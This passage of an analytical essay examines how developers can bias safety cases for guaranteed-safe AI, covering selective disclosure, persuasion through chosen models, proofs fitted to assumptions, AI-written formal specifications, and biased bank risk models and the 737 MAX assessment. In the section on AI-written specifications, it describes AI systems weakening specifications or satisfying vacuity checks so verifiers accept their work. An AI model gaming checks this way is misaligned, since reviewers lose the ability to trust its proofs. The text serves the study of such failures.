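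In the earlier example, the reviewer takes the omission of fire to mean a 0.68 chance that fire is a serious hazard. A developer that has not studied fire has to accept that estimate. Suppose it commissions a private study that has a 0.7 chance of finding that fire is harmless. If it finds that, the developer can include fire and bring the estimate down to 0. Otherwise the developer says nothing and the estimate stays at 0.68. The average estimate after a study is 0.3 × 0.68, or about 0.20, so the reviewer's suspicion gives the developer a reason to investigate.

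A perfectly enforced duty to report the results would remove this reason. Developers would then omit fire only if they had not studied it, so the reviewer's estimate after an omission would correctly be 0.30. A study would change that estimate to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The average would still be 0.30, so a developer that cared only about the reviewer's average estimate would not pay for the study. The duty would make developers disclose serious results, but it could also encourage an engineer who suspects that hot conductors are a problem to avoid the study that would confirm it.

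### Whether people are sceptical enough

The theory assumes that the receiver draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, an experiment with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. They also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and asked receivers for their own beliefs.

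Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

The senders predicted the receivers well, so their silence looks like a sensible response to people who would give them the benefit of the doubt. Developers in the battery example have the same incentive. If every developer has a measurement but the reviewer always treats silence as average, at 2.5 in 1,000, developers with figures of 3 and 4 will both keep quiet, although their true average is 3.5. In the calculation for one missing hazard, a reviewer who did not adjust for the omission would stay at 0.30 when the right answer was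 0.68.

The finding about feedback is the most worrying for safety reviews. An experimenter can give receivers feedback round after round, but a reviewer of grid controllers may wait years for any. If an omitted fire hazard causes one fire every 50 years at each site where it is serious, a reviewer who approved ten such sites would see a fire about once every five years, and would learn very little about which omissions had been harmless. Professional reviewers have training and responsibilities that players in an experiment lack, so they may start out more sceptical, but they would still have few chances to learn whether their level of scepticism was about right.

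Senders outside the laboratory often disclose more than the simplest theory predicts. Smith notes that company managers frequently disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or because they fear lawsuits. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which the classical models rule out. They attribute these to disclosure costs that vary between firms and that outsiders cannot observe.

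A developer that expects to bring many systems before the same reviewer may have similar reasons to be candid. If developers report half the serious hazards they know about (b = 0.5), the probability in the original case falls from 0.68 to 0.56. The reviewer would need some evidence that the developer is this candid before relying on the lower figure. The best evidence would be past disclosures that hurt the developer.

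### Hazards that the reviewer has not thought of

A reviewer can make these inferences only after noticing that fire is missing. Grossman's buyers know that a box could hold up to 100 apples, and Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data the seller has. But nobody knows all the ways a battery on a power line can do harm. For 12 years, the proofs about the Wi-Fi handshake left out the resending of messages, and experts inferred nothing from the omission because they hadn't noticed it.

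One of Milgrom's results helps a little with unnamed hazards. He considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, say 10 out of 40, where all 40 are independent and of a similar kind. The seller reports the 10 most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the other 30 is no better than the worst of those 10. A reviewer with time for only 10 hazard analyses could reason the same way. If the least reassuring of the 10 gives a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000, the reviewer should assume that each missing hazard is at least that risky, without having to name any of them. This works only if the reviewer knows that the developer chose the 10 from a longer list of comparable hazards.

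Without such a list, a reviewer can still have a general doubt, such as the earlier one-in-twenty chance that the model misdescribes the grid in some way that matters. A developer can do little to answer a doubt that isn't about a specific hazard. Even a verified statement that the developer had reported everything it knew would not cover what it did not know. Unravelling depends on disclosure improving the reviewer's opinion, so the developer has no reason to report more if the doubt stays the same whatever it reports.

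A reviewer who looks for absences without an independent list of hazards will soon find too many. The battery model also leaves out meteorites and the colour of the casing, for example. The formula gives sensible results for such omissions one at a time. No developer would bother to model them, so a is close to 0 and their absence is not suspicious. Most also have a tiny initial probability of being serious, but these probabilities can add up. If 1,000 independent omissions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being serious, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is. That figure results from the number of possibilities considered and is not evidence that the developer has hidden anything.

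A developer might hide a missing hazard from a busy reviewer by modelling hundreds of minor ones, because omissions are easier to overlook in a longer list. But if the reviewer does notice that fire is missing from a list of 400 hazards, the length of the list makes the omission more suspicious, because the developer was clearly willing to include minor hazards.

### What suspicion costs honest modellers

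Of the 440 omissions in the table, 200 come from developers who did not know whether fire was serious, and fire was harmless in 140 of those cases. A reviewer who refuses approval whenever the probability of a serious hazard exceeds one half would refuse all 440. That may be justified if a fire would be disastrous and further study takes little effort, but it would also burden the developers of the 140 systems for which fire was harmless.

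A uniform rule would hurt small firms most. A large battery company might well have studied fire, whereas a start-up with six engineers might have only a 0.3 chance of knowing the answer. With the other assumptions unchanged, the start-up's omission implies a probability of 0.38, so treating it like the large company and using 0.68 would overstate its risk. But a reviewer who makes allowances for ignorance also gives firms a reason to appear ignorant, and a large company could leave the safety case to a small subsidiary that has never run a fire test.

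Blanket suspicion can also penalise developers for being candid. A conscientious developer might state in its submission that the model does not represent fire. The statement shows that the developer had thought of fire, and it may alert a reviewer who would otherwise have missed the omission. If the reviewer then assumes that the developer certainly knows the answer and could have included fire with no extra work, the estimate rises to 1. Without that statement, the estimate would be 0.68 if the reviewer noticed that fire was missing, and there would be no suspicion if the reviewer didn't.

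Developers who expect that response will stop listing what their models exclude, and reviewers will lose one of their few ways to identify missing hazards. The inference behind the response is also mistaken, because naming a hazard shows only that a developer is aware of it, whereas k is the probability that the developer knows how serious it is. A firm can know that batteries catch fire without knowing how likely a fire is at a particular site, and finding out usually costs money.

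## Choosing a model because the proof goes through

A reviewer can partly guard against a developer that reveals only favourable facts by treating missing information as a bad sign. But a developer that publishes every fact and test result can still influence the reviewer, because it chooses which tests to run and which model to use to interpret the results.

### Choosing the test

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed the choice of tests in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their main example is a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a case and must then show the judge whatever the investigation finds.

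The same arithmetic applies to batteries. Suppose 30 of every 100 batteries are safe, and a reviewer approves any battery that is at least as likely to be safe as not. With no test, the reviewer approves none. The developer then designs a test that all 30 safe batteries pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half the batteries that pass are safe, so the reviewer approves all 60. The reviewer knows exactly how the test works and reasons correctly, but still approves twice as many batteries as are safe.

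A well-chosen test can't make this reviewer too optimistic on average. The reviewer gives 60 batteries a 0.5 chance of being safe and the other 40 no chance, which averages to 0.3, the true share of safe batteries. A well-chosen model can raise that average above the true share, because it changes how the reviewer interprets the results.

### Choosing the model

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who hides nothing and instead proposes a way to interpret data that everyone can see. The receiver starts with prior beliefs, μ₀, about which state of the world is the true one, and with a default model, d. A model m gives the probability, π(h | ω), of seeing the data h in each possible state ω. The fit of the model is the overall probability it gives to the data:

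Pr(h | m) = the sum over all states ω of μ₀(ω) × π(h | ω)

The receiver adopts a proposed model if it fits the data at least as well as the default, and then updates their beliefs as if the model were true.

Suppose a town tests a battery controller for ten days, and the line overloads only on the first two. The reviewer initially thinks the controller is equally likely to be good or bad, and expects a good one to fail on 5% of days and a bad one on 20%. Under this default model, the record has a probability of about 0.0017 if the controller is good and 0.0067 if it is bad. The model's fit is the average of these two probabilities, 0.0042, and the probability that the controller is bad rises to 0.80.

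The developer now explains that any controller will fail on its first two days, while operators calibrate the sensors, so only the later days are informative. Under this model, the record has a probability of 0.95⁸, or 0.66, if the controller is good and 0.8⁸, or 0.17, if it is bad. The fit is 0.42, about a hundred times higher than before. The reviewer adopts the model, and the probability that the controller is bad falls from 0.80 to 0.20.

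The explanation may be true, but the developer proposed it after seeing which days went wrong, and the fit criterion doesn't penalize that. If the failures had come on days six and seven, an explanation based on a software update would have fitted just as well.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. The information component is what the receiver would gain by switching from the default model to the true one. The framing component is the further change from using the persuader's model instead of the true one. If calibration really takes one day, the reviewer in the example has learned something true about sensors but has also wrongly dismissed the second failure.

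The fit criterion does set a limit on persuasion. By Bayes' theorem, the receiver's new belief in a state ω is μ₀(ω) × π(h | ω) divided by the fit of the adopted model. Since π(h | ω) is at most 1 and the adopted model fits at least as well as the default,

new belief in ω ≤ μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | d)

If the reviewer's default model had given the record a probability of 0.9, no rival model could have raised the probability of a good controller above 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With a probability of 0.0042 instead, the formula gives a number far above 1, so it sets no limit. Long, detailed records tend to have a low probability under any model that includes chance, which makes the reviewer easier to mislead even if the default model is true.

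Hearing from the developer's opponents may not help much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when persuaders compete, the data tend to have little effect on beliefs, because each persuader has to offer a better-fitting model than the other, and better-fitting models move beliefs less. In the extreme case, the model implies that the ten days had to turn out exactly as they did, whatever the controller was like. It fits perfectly and returns the reviewer to even odds, as if the trial had never happened. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several audiences does better by tailoring a private message to each. A developer might, for example, give the grid company, the insurer and the regulator three different models of the same battery.

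### Models prepared before the results

The developer in the last example knew how the trial had gone. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a sender who doesn't know what the receiver will observe but can supply several models in advance. The receiver then adopts whichever model is most plausible given what they observe.

Suppose next summer's trial will either set off an overload alarm or not. The reviewer again starts with even odds, and expects an alarm with probability 0.1 from a good controller and 0.7 from a bad one. The developer supplies two models:

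| | Alarm if good | Alarm if bad | Fit if no alarm | Fit if alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Alarms are a bad sign" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Alarms show that the protection works" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If there is no alarm, the reviewer adopts the model in which alarms are a bad sign, and the probability that the controller is good rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If there is an alarm, the reviewer adopts the other model and again gets about 0.71. A reviewer who used a single model could not become more confident in both cases.

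This method also has limits. In a trial with two possible outcomes, any model gives at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more, and any model the reviewer adopts after seeing that outcome must give it at least as high a probability. So if the reviewer had started with a 0.3 probability that the controller was good, no set of models could have guaranteed a final probability above 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The two models also contradict each other, and a reviewer who read them side by side would notice.

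*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a more demanding receiver, who rejects any model that gets the overall frequency of each kind of news wrong. Suppose the reviewer knows from other sites that 40% of such trials set off an alarm. Both of the developer's models fail this check, since they predict alarms in 30% and 70% of trials. Any single model that passes it leaves the reviewer's average belief unchanged.

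But the check offers much less protection if the developer can choose its model after seeing the trial's result. After a quiet trial, it could propose that good controllers never cause alarms and bad ones do so 80% of the time. After an alarm, it could propose the reverse. Either model predicts alarms in 40% of trials, and the reviewer ends up at least 83% confident that the controller is good. Ispano finds that both parties can benefit when the persuader can vary the model with the news, even though the models are incoherent taken together. To rule this out, the reviewer would have to make the developer commit to a model before the trial.

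### From fitting the data to passing the proof

A developer who wants a safety proof needs a model that fits the data and also lets the proof succeed. The battery model assigns no probabilities to demand, so it fits the records as long as every reading is within its limits. If the highest demand in ten years was 108 MW, any limit of 108 MW or more fits. The proof works for limits up to 110 MW, so the developer can choose any limit from 108 to 110 MW. If the only records came from a mild spring with a peak of 95 MW, the range would be 95 to 110 MW.

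Ten years of records also can't show that demand will never exceed 110 MW. Suppose it does so in one year out of 20. Ten years without such a peak would still have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The developer's model, which rules out such peaks, gives the same record a probability of 1, so a reviewer who judges models by how well they fit the record will prefer it. But over a battery life of 20 years, the chance of at least one peak above 110 MW would be about 0.64.

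The developer can also revise the assumptions and try again until a proof succeeds. Suppose a controller is unsafe, and there are 20 plausible models of its surroundings. Under each one there is a 0.1 chance that the controller passes anyway, because the model omits whatever makes it unsafe. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one model passes it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The developer can then submit that model with a valid proof.

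How strongly a proof supports a controller's safety therefore depends on how many models the developer tried, which the certificate doesn't show. Suppose that under any one model a safe controller would pass with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1, and that the reviewer initially considers the two equally likely. If the developer tried only one model, a proof lowers the probability that the controller is unsafe to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the developer was free to try all 20, a safe controller would almost certainly pass under at least one, and an unsafe controller would do so with probability of about 0.88. A proof then lowers the probability that the controller is unsafe only to 0.88/1.88, or about 0.47.

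The figure of 0.88 assumes that the models' results are independent, which is unrealistic. Models built by the same engineers reflect the same data, textbooks and habits, and if all 20 contain the same wrong line rating, they may all pass the controller or all fail it. If the models fall into four groups of five, with every model in a group giving the same result, the probability that at least one passes the controller drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If all 20 always give the same result, it is 0.1. The probability can also be higher than 0.88. If no two models could both pass the controller, ten models would be enough to make a pass certain.

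However, a failed proof often comes with a counterexample, such as a day with six hours of demand at 111 MW, that shows the developer which assumption to tighten. A developer with this guidance might need only two or three attempts, fewer than one who picks models at random.

Revising a model after a failed proof is often legitimate. An engineer might have allowed for 150 MW because nobody had looked at the demand records, and the failure is a good reason to look. But if engineers check assumptions only when a proof fails, they will correct the assumptions that were too pessimistic and leave those that were too optimistic. A team can make this mistake without intending to mislead anyone.

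### An assumption at the edge

The proof for the power line succeeds with nothing to spare. If demand can reach D megawatts and stay above 100 MW for h hours, the battery's energy is sufficient only if

(D − 100) × h ≤ 60

With D at 110 and h at 6, the left side is exactly 60, the battery's capacity in MWh. Raising the demand limit to 111 MW would take 66 MWh, and 120 MW would take 120 MWh. A suspicious reviewer might conclude that the developer worked backwards from the battery to the largest demand it could handle.

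The match could be innocent, though, because engineers size batteries to meet demand. If the grid company forecast a worst case of 110 MW for 6 hours and ordered the cheapest battery that would cover it, the numbers would match exactly, and a bigger battery would have wasted the town's money.

How strongly the match suggests fitting therefore depends on how the battery's size was chosen. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 0.2 probability that the developer fitted the demand limit to the battery, and that nine in ten fitted models end up within 1% of the edge. If engineers ordered the battery to match a forecast, perhaps six in ten unfitted models would also be that close, and the match raises the probability of fitting only to 0.27. If the battery came in a standard size, perhaps one in 20 unfitted models would be that close, and the probability rises to 0.82.

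The order of events is a useful clue, because a limit that first appears in the developer's submission, after the battery was bought, could have been fitted to the battery, while a demand forecast that the grid company published before anyone chose the battery could not. Comparing sites can also help. Suppose two towns have nearly identical demand records, but one has a 60 MWh battery and the other a 48 MWh battery. If the developer assumes a limit of 110 MW for the first town and 108 MW for the second, the limits vary with battery size rather than with the towns' demand.

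Changes between drafts can also suggest that a developer chose a model to make the proof go through. Suppose the developer gets new records of demand at 112 MW for three hours and replaces "110 MW for 6 hours" with "112 MW for 5 hours". The new limits again require exactly 60 MWh. Shortening the peak by an hour may be justified, but not by the new records, and the proof would have failed without it.

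Good design usually leaves some reserve, especially for a battery that loses capacity with age. The assumed capacity may already allow for this. If the battery holds 75 MWh when new and the manufacturer guarantees at least 60 MWh for its whole working life, the battery has a reserve that the model leaves out. If 60 MWh is the capacity on the day of delivery, the safety guarantee will fail as the battery ages, whether the developer chose that figure to make the proof go through or forgot about ageing.

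### When proofs become cheap

The work that proofs required used to discourage this kind of search. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that when people did verification by hand, they had to redo much of it whenever requirements changed. A team that needed six months for each proof would take ten years to try 20 sets of assumptions, while an AI system that could do each proof overnight would take less than three weeks.

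ARIA's programme is building tools that would make such searches even faster. Ammann wants many AI agents to explore proofs in parallel and use counterexamples from failed attempts in the next round. The tools are also supposed to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. A reviewer could use those records to see how many models the developer tried before the one it submitted, if the developer shares them.

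Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how easy proofs have become to produce. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

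The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of 239 of these tests into formal statements that the program must exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Since the tests already existed, Anthropic had less freedom to pick properties that suited the proofs than a developer who writes a specification from scratch. It could still choose which tests to attempt, but it is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so outsiders can see at least some of the failures.

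The guarantee assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, so it doesn't cover faults that occur only when two threads interfere with each other. Most servers and phones use other types of processor, which run different machine code. The property is also modest enough that an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. As EconoTimes points out, the proofs don't establish that the libraries are free of other bugs.

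When the work uncovered bugs, Claude patched them. Changing the program is a better response to a failed proof than changing the assumptions, because it makes the software safer. The developer of a grid controller could likewise buy a larger battery, but lowering the assumed demand limit costs nothing.

Writing the statements to be proved is now a large part of the work in formal verification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour on a cryptography project went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. For a full protocol, someone may have to audit a thousand lines of formal statements, though Succinct found this much easier than checking the original paper's arguments by hand. Succinct's staff were revising the statements to match what they meant, but an outsider who saw only the final version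 of a safety specification could not tell whether it had been revised for that reason or to make a proof go through.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system also wrote the formal model. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code programming tool at Anthropic, had Claude formalise one of the company's software kits, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A bug that Claude finds is real even if its model is incomplete.

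### Specifications that AI systems write

An AI system may also produce a specification that is too weak without anyone intending it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often verified programs come with a meaningful specification. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal claim about what the result should be, and only 1.9% contained a claim that referred to a separately defined specification.

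For most of these programs, the verifier had checked, for example, whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether it gave the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the earlier method, whose example prompt contained no claims about correctness for the model to imitate. They also warn that the 1.9% figure doesn't mean that all other specifications are empty, since a program can state a useful property without referring to a separate definition.

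A specification can have the right form and still be too weak. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose formal claims don't refer to the separate specification. On two sets of problems in the programming language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the translation into Rust or in the tests themselves. A more direct check on the second set turned each proved property into a small program and tested whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had been verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed this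 check and three related ones.

In these systems, the AI typically revises its output until the verifier accepts it. If the AI is allowed to change the specification as well as the program, weakening the specification can be the quickest way to finish. An automatic check for weak specifications helps, but the AI can satisfy that check too without improving the specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the rule they use would accept a reference to a property that is always true.

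AI systems can write much better specifications when that is their task. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude on CLEVER, a benchmark whose problems require both a specification and a verified program. They judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, and the benchmark's own scoring also accepted those for 81.3%. The low figures in the Dafny experiment therefore seem to be due more to the task the system was given than to the limits of current models. But CLEVER's problems are short and come with a description of the correct behaviour, whereas nobody has such a description of everything a grid controller should avoid.

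Even in mathematics, where the intended statement is usually much clearer, AI systems sometimes prove the wrong statement. Of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 38 did not state the theorem their paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Readers could discover this by comparing each file with its paper. If a developer supplies only a formal specification, without a separate account of what it should mean, a reviewer can't make that comparison.

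## What happened when regulated firms wrote their own risk models

No GS AI system has been in use long enough to show whether developers bias their world models in their own favor. But banks and aircraft makers have for decades written risk models that help determine what their regulators allow, and outsiders have compared some of those models with what happened later.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

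A bank funds its loans with money borrowed from depositors and other lenders, and with its owners' money, which regulators call capital. Losses use up the owners' money first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Banks tend to hold less capital than society would like, because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue shift some of the cost of failure to others. Regulators therefore set a minimum. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether the company was sound or close to bankruptcy. Since riskier companies pay higher interest, this gave banks a reason to prefer them.

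Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk models if a supervisor approved them. For each company it lends to, the bank estimates the probability of default, the chance that the company will fail to meet its debts within the next year. A formula set by regulators turns the estimate into a capital requirement. The bank thus writes something like a world model, while regulators control whether and how banks use it. In an example from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), raising the estimate from 0.38%, the median in the paper's data, to 0.54% raises the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to €6.09.

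### German loans under two sets of rules

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only the 45 largest adopted the new approach. They moved their loans over one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, and the process could take five years. In the meantime, they estimated default probabilities both for loans they had moved and for loans they had not, but only the estimates for the moved loans affected their capital requirements.

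Behn and colleagues used this overlap to compare estimates for companies that borrowed from two such banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the same quantity for the same company, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. That bank's estimates were 22 to 29% lower than the other's. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's general tendency to estimate high or low in a given year.

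The companies' later defaults showed which estimates were wrong. From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated chance of default was 1.8% for loans where the estimate counted and 2.6% for the others, but loans in the first group defaulted more often. The table divides the 237,985 loans in the first group into four equal parts.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
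|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks' estimates were furthest off for the companies that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers the capital requirement most. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. For loans from the best-capitalised banks, the bias reversed.

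Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The bias came mainly from new lending. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The bias may have entered through information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's poor opinion of a company's managers, which a bank has less reason to record when doing so raises its capital requirement.

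Supervisors had required banks to use each model internally for at least three years before approving it. The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. A model can therefore rank companies well and still underestimate the risk of nearly all of them.

The banks may have known that the estimates were low, because they charged average interest of 8.8% on the loans where estimates counted and 7.9% on the others. Rates on the first group were also higher when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same period. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because they had to infer interest rates from companies' accounts and could do so for only 11,759 annual loan records.

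### Trading losses and shared loans

Banks also model the risk of their trading in shares, bonds and currencies. They report a figure called value at risk, which their trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A higher figure means a higher capital requirement. A day when losses exceed the figure is called an "exception". A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher figure, so it should have exceptions no more often than a cautious bank.

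Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, so a reviewer who looked only at the overall average would have found nothing wrong. But the average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The models overstated risk in calm years and understated it during the crisis, when accurate figures mattered most.

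The crisis surprised many people, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, allowing for each bank's usual number of exceptions. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Banks with little capital also adjusted their reported risk less in response to market volatility, which suggests they were using their freedom to choose the model's inputs.

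Regulators count each bank's exceptions over the past year, and a fifth exception brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of this threshold. Those just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below it. They argue that a bank's incentives change abruptly at that point but the quality of its model is unlikely to. The sample of 16 banks probably includes few quarters so close to the threshold, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

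An inaccurate model can also easily pass this check. A bank whose losses exceed its reported figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has about a 0.44 chance of having four or fewer exceptions over 250 independent trading days. A bank with an accurate model has about a 0.11 chance of having five or more.

When several banks share a large loan, a reviewer can compare their risk estimates without waiting for a default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 shared loans in a programme run by US regulators, measuring how far each estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

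Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower probabilities of default, by 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in capital ratio. The gap between banks with low and high capital could reach a full percentage point across a portfolio. The link was stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, for which there was less public information to check the bank's estimates against.

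Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, not with later defaults, so their results do not show which banks were right. But low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests those banks set rates using information missing from their reported estimates. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), came to the same conclusions.

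### Honest reasons for low estimates

Competition can produce low estimates even if every bank is honest. Suppose a company's true chance of default is 1%, and three banks estimate it at 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business and the official register records 0.8%. The three estimates are correct on average, but the recorded one is 20% too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. A town that buys its battery controller from whichever developer certifies the lowest risk would face the same problem.

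Behn and colleagues accept that the winner's curse may have contributed to their results. But the winner's curse does not easily explain the interest rates, because a bank that honestly thought a company was unusually safe would normally charge it less, not more.

Rigid rules could also have made the estimates worse, because supervisors discouraged banks from overriding an approved model too often, while loan officers could change interest rates as soon as they learned something new. If rigidity were the main cause, banks with more freedom should have produced better estimates. But when Behn and colleagues compared two versions of the approach, banks that could also estimate how much they would lose in a default reported lower risk and had higher losses. The researchers had too little data to confirm this with the more demanding statistical comparisons.

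Plosser and Santos considered whether low-capital banks gave lower risk estimates because they were more willing to take risks, or because they joined only the loans they thought unusually safe. They found some support for the second explanation, since banks that took part in fewer loans gave lower estimates. But the link between low capital and low estimates remained after they allowed for this. It also appeared when they compared each bank with itself over time, which a permanent taste for risk would not explain.

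Some of the evidence for strategic behaviour is weaker than it first appears. Behn and colleagues found the largest bias for the safest companies, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks understated risk most for risky companies, where saving the same amount takes a larger reduction. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different measures and samples. But each team interpreted its own pattern as a sign of strategic behaviour, and if strategic behaviour could explain either pattern, finding one of them gives it little support.

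More persuasively, all three studies link low reported risk to a shortage of capital, despite covering different countries and using different methods. Incentives almost certainly affected the figures, but nobody can say how much of the bias was deliberate. Deliberate or not, it left the banks with less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended. Basel III, the next agreement, limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to assets that does not depend on the bank's estimates of risk.

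### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When either of two sensors indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS could move the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

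Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS did this at the wrong time. Manufacturers rate such hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements for design, procedures and training. Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced this rating to Boeing's assumptions about pilots. According to the board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately act to relieve the force on the controls and would follow any procedure they had memorised for such a failure.

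Boeing tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faults that might cause MCAS to activate, such as a bad sensor reading. In flight, a bad reading could also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produce warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew might therefore have to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the single problem that pilots faced in the simulator.

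This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. One sensor's reading was about 20 degrees higher than the other's. In about the last six minutes, the software moved the stabilizer nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only in part, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they switched off the motor that drives the stabilizer and continued safely, adjusting it by hand.

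Nine days after the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, ordered that the flight manual include a description of the repeated nose-down movements and instructions to switch off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa after another faulty sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor was apparently on again about half a minute before impact, and the software moved the nose down once more. The first flight had lasted about 12 minutes and the second about 6, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

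Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. Even the crew that landed safely had not responded as quickly as the assessment assumed.

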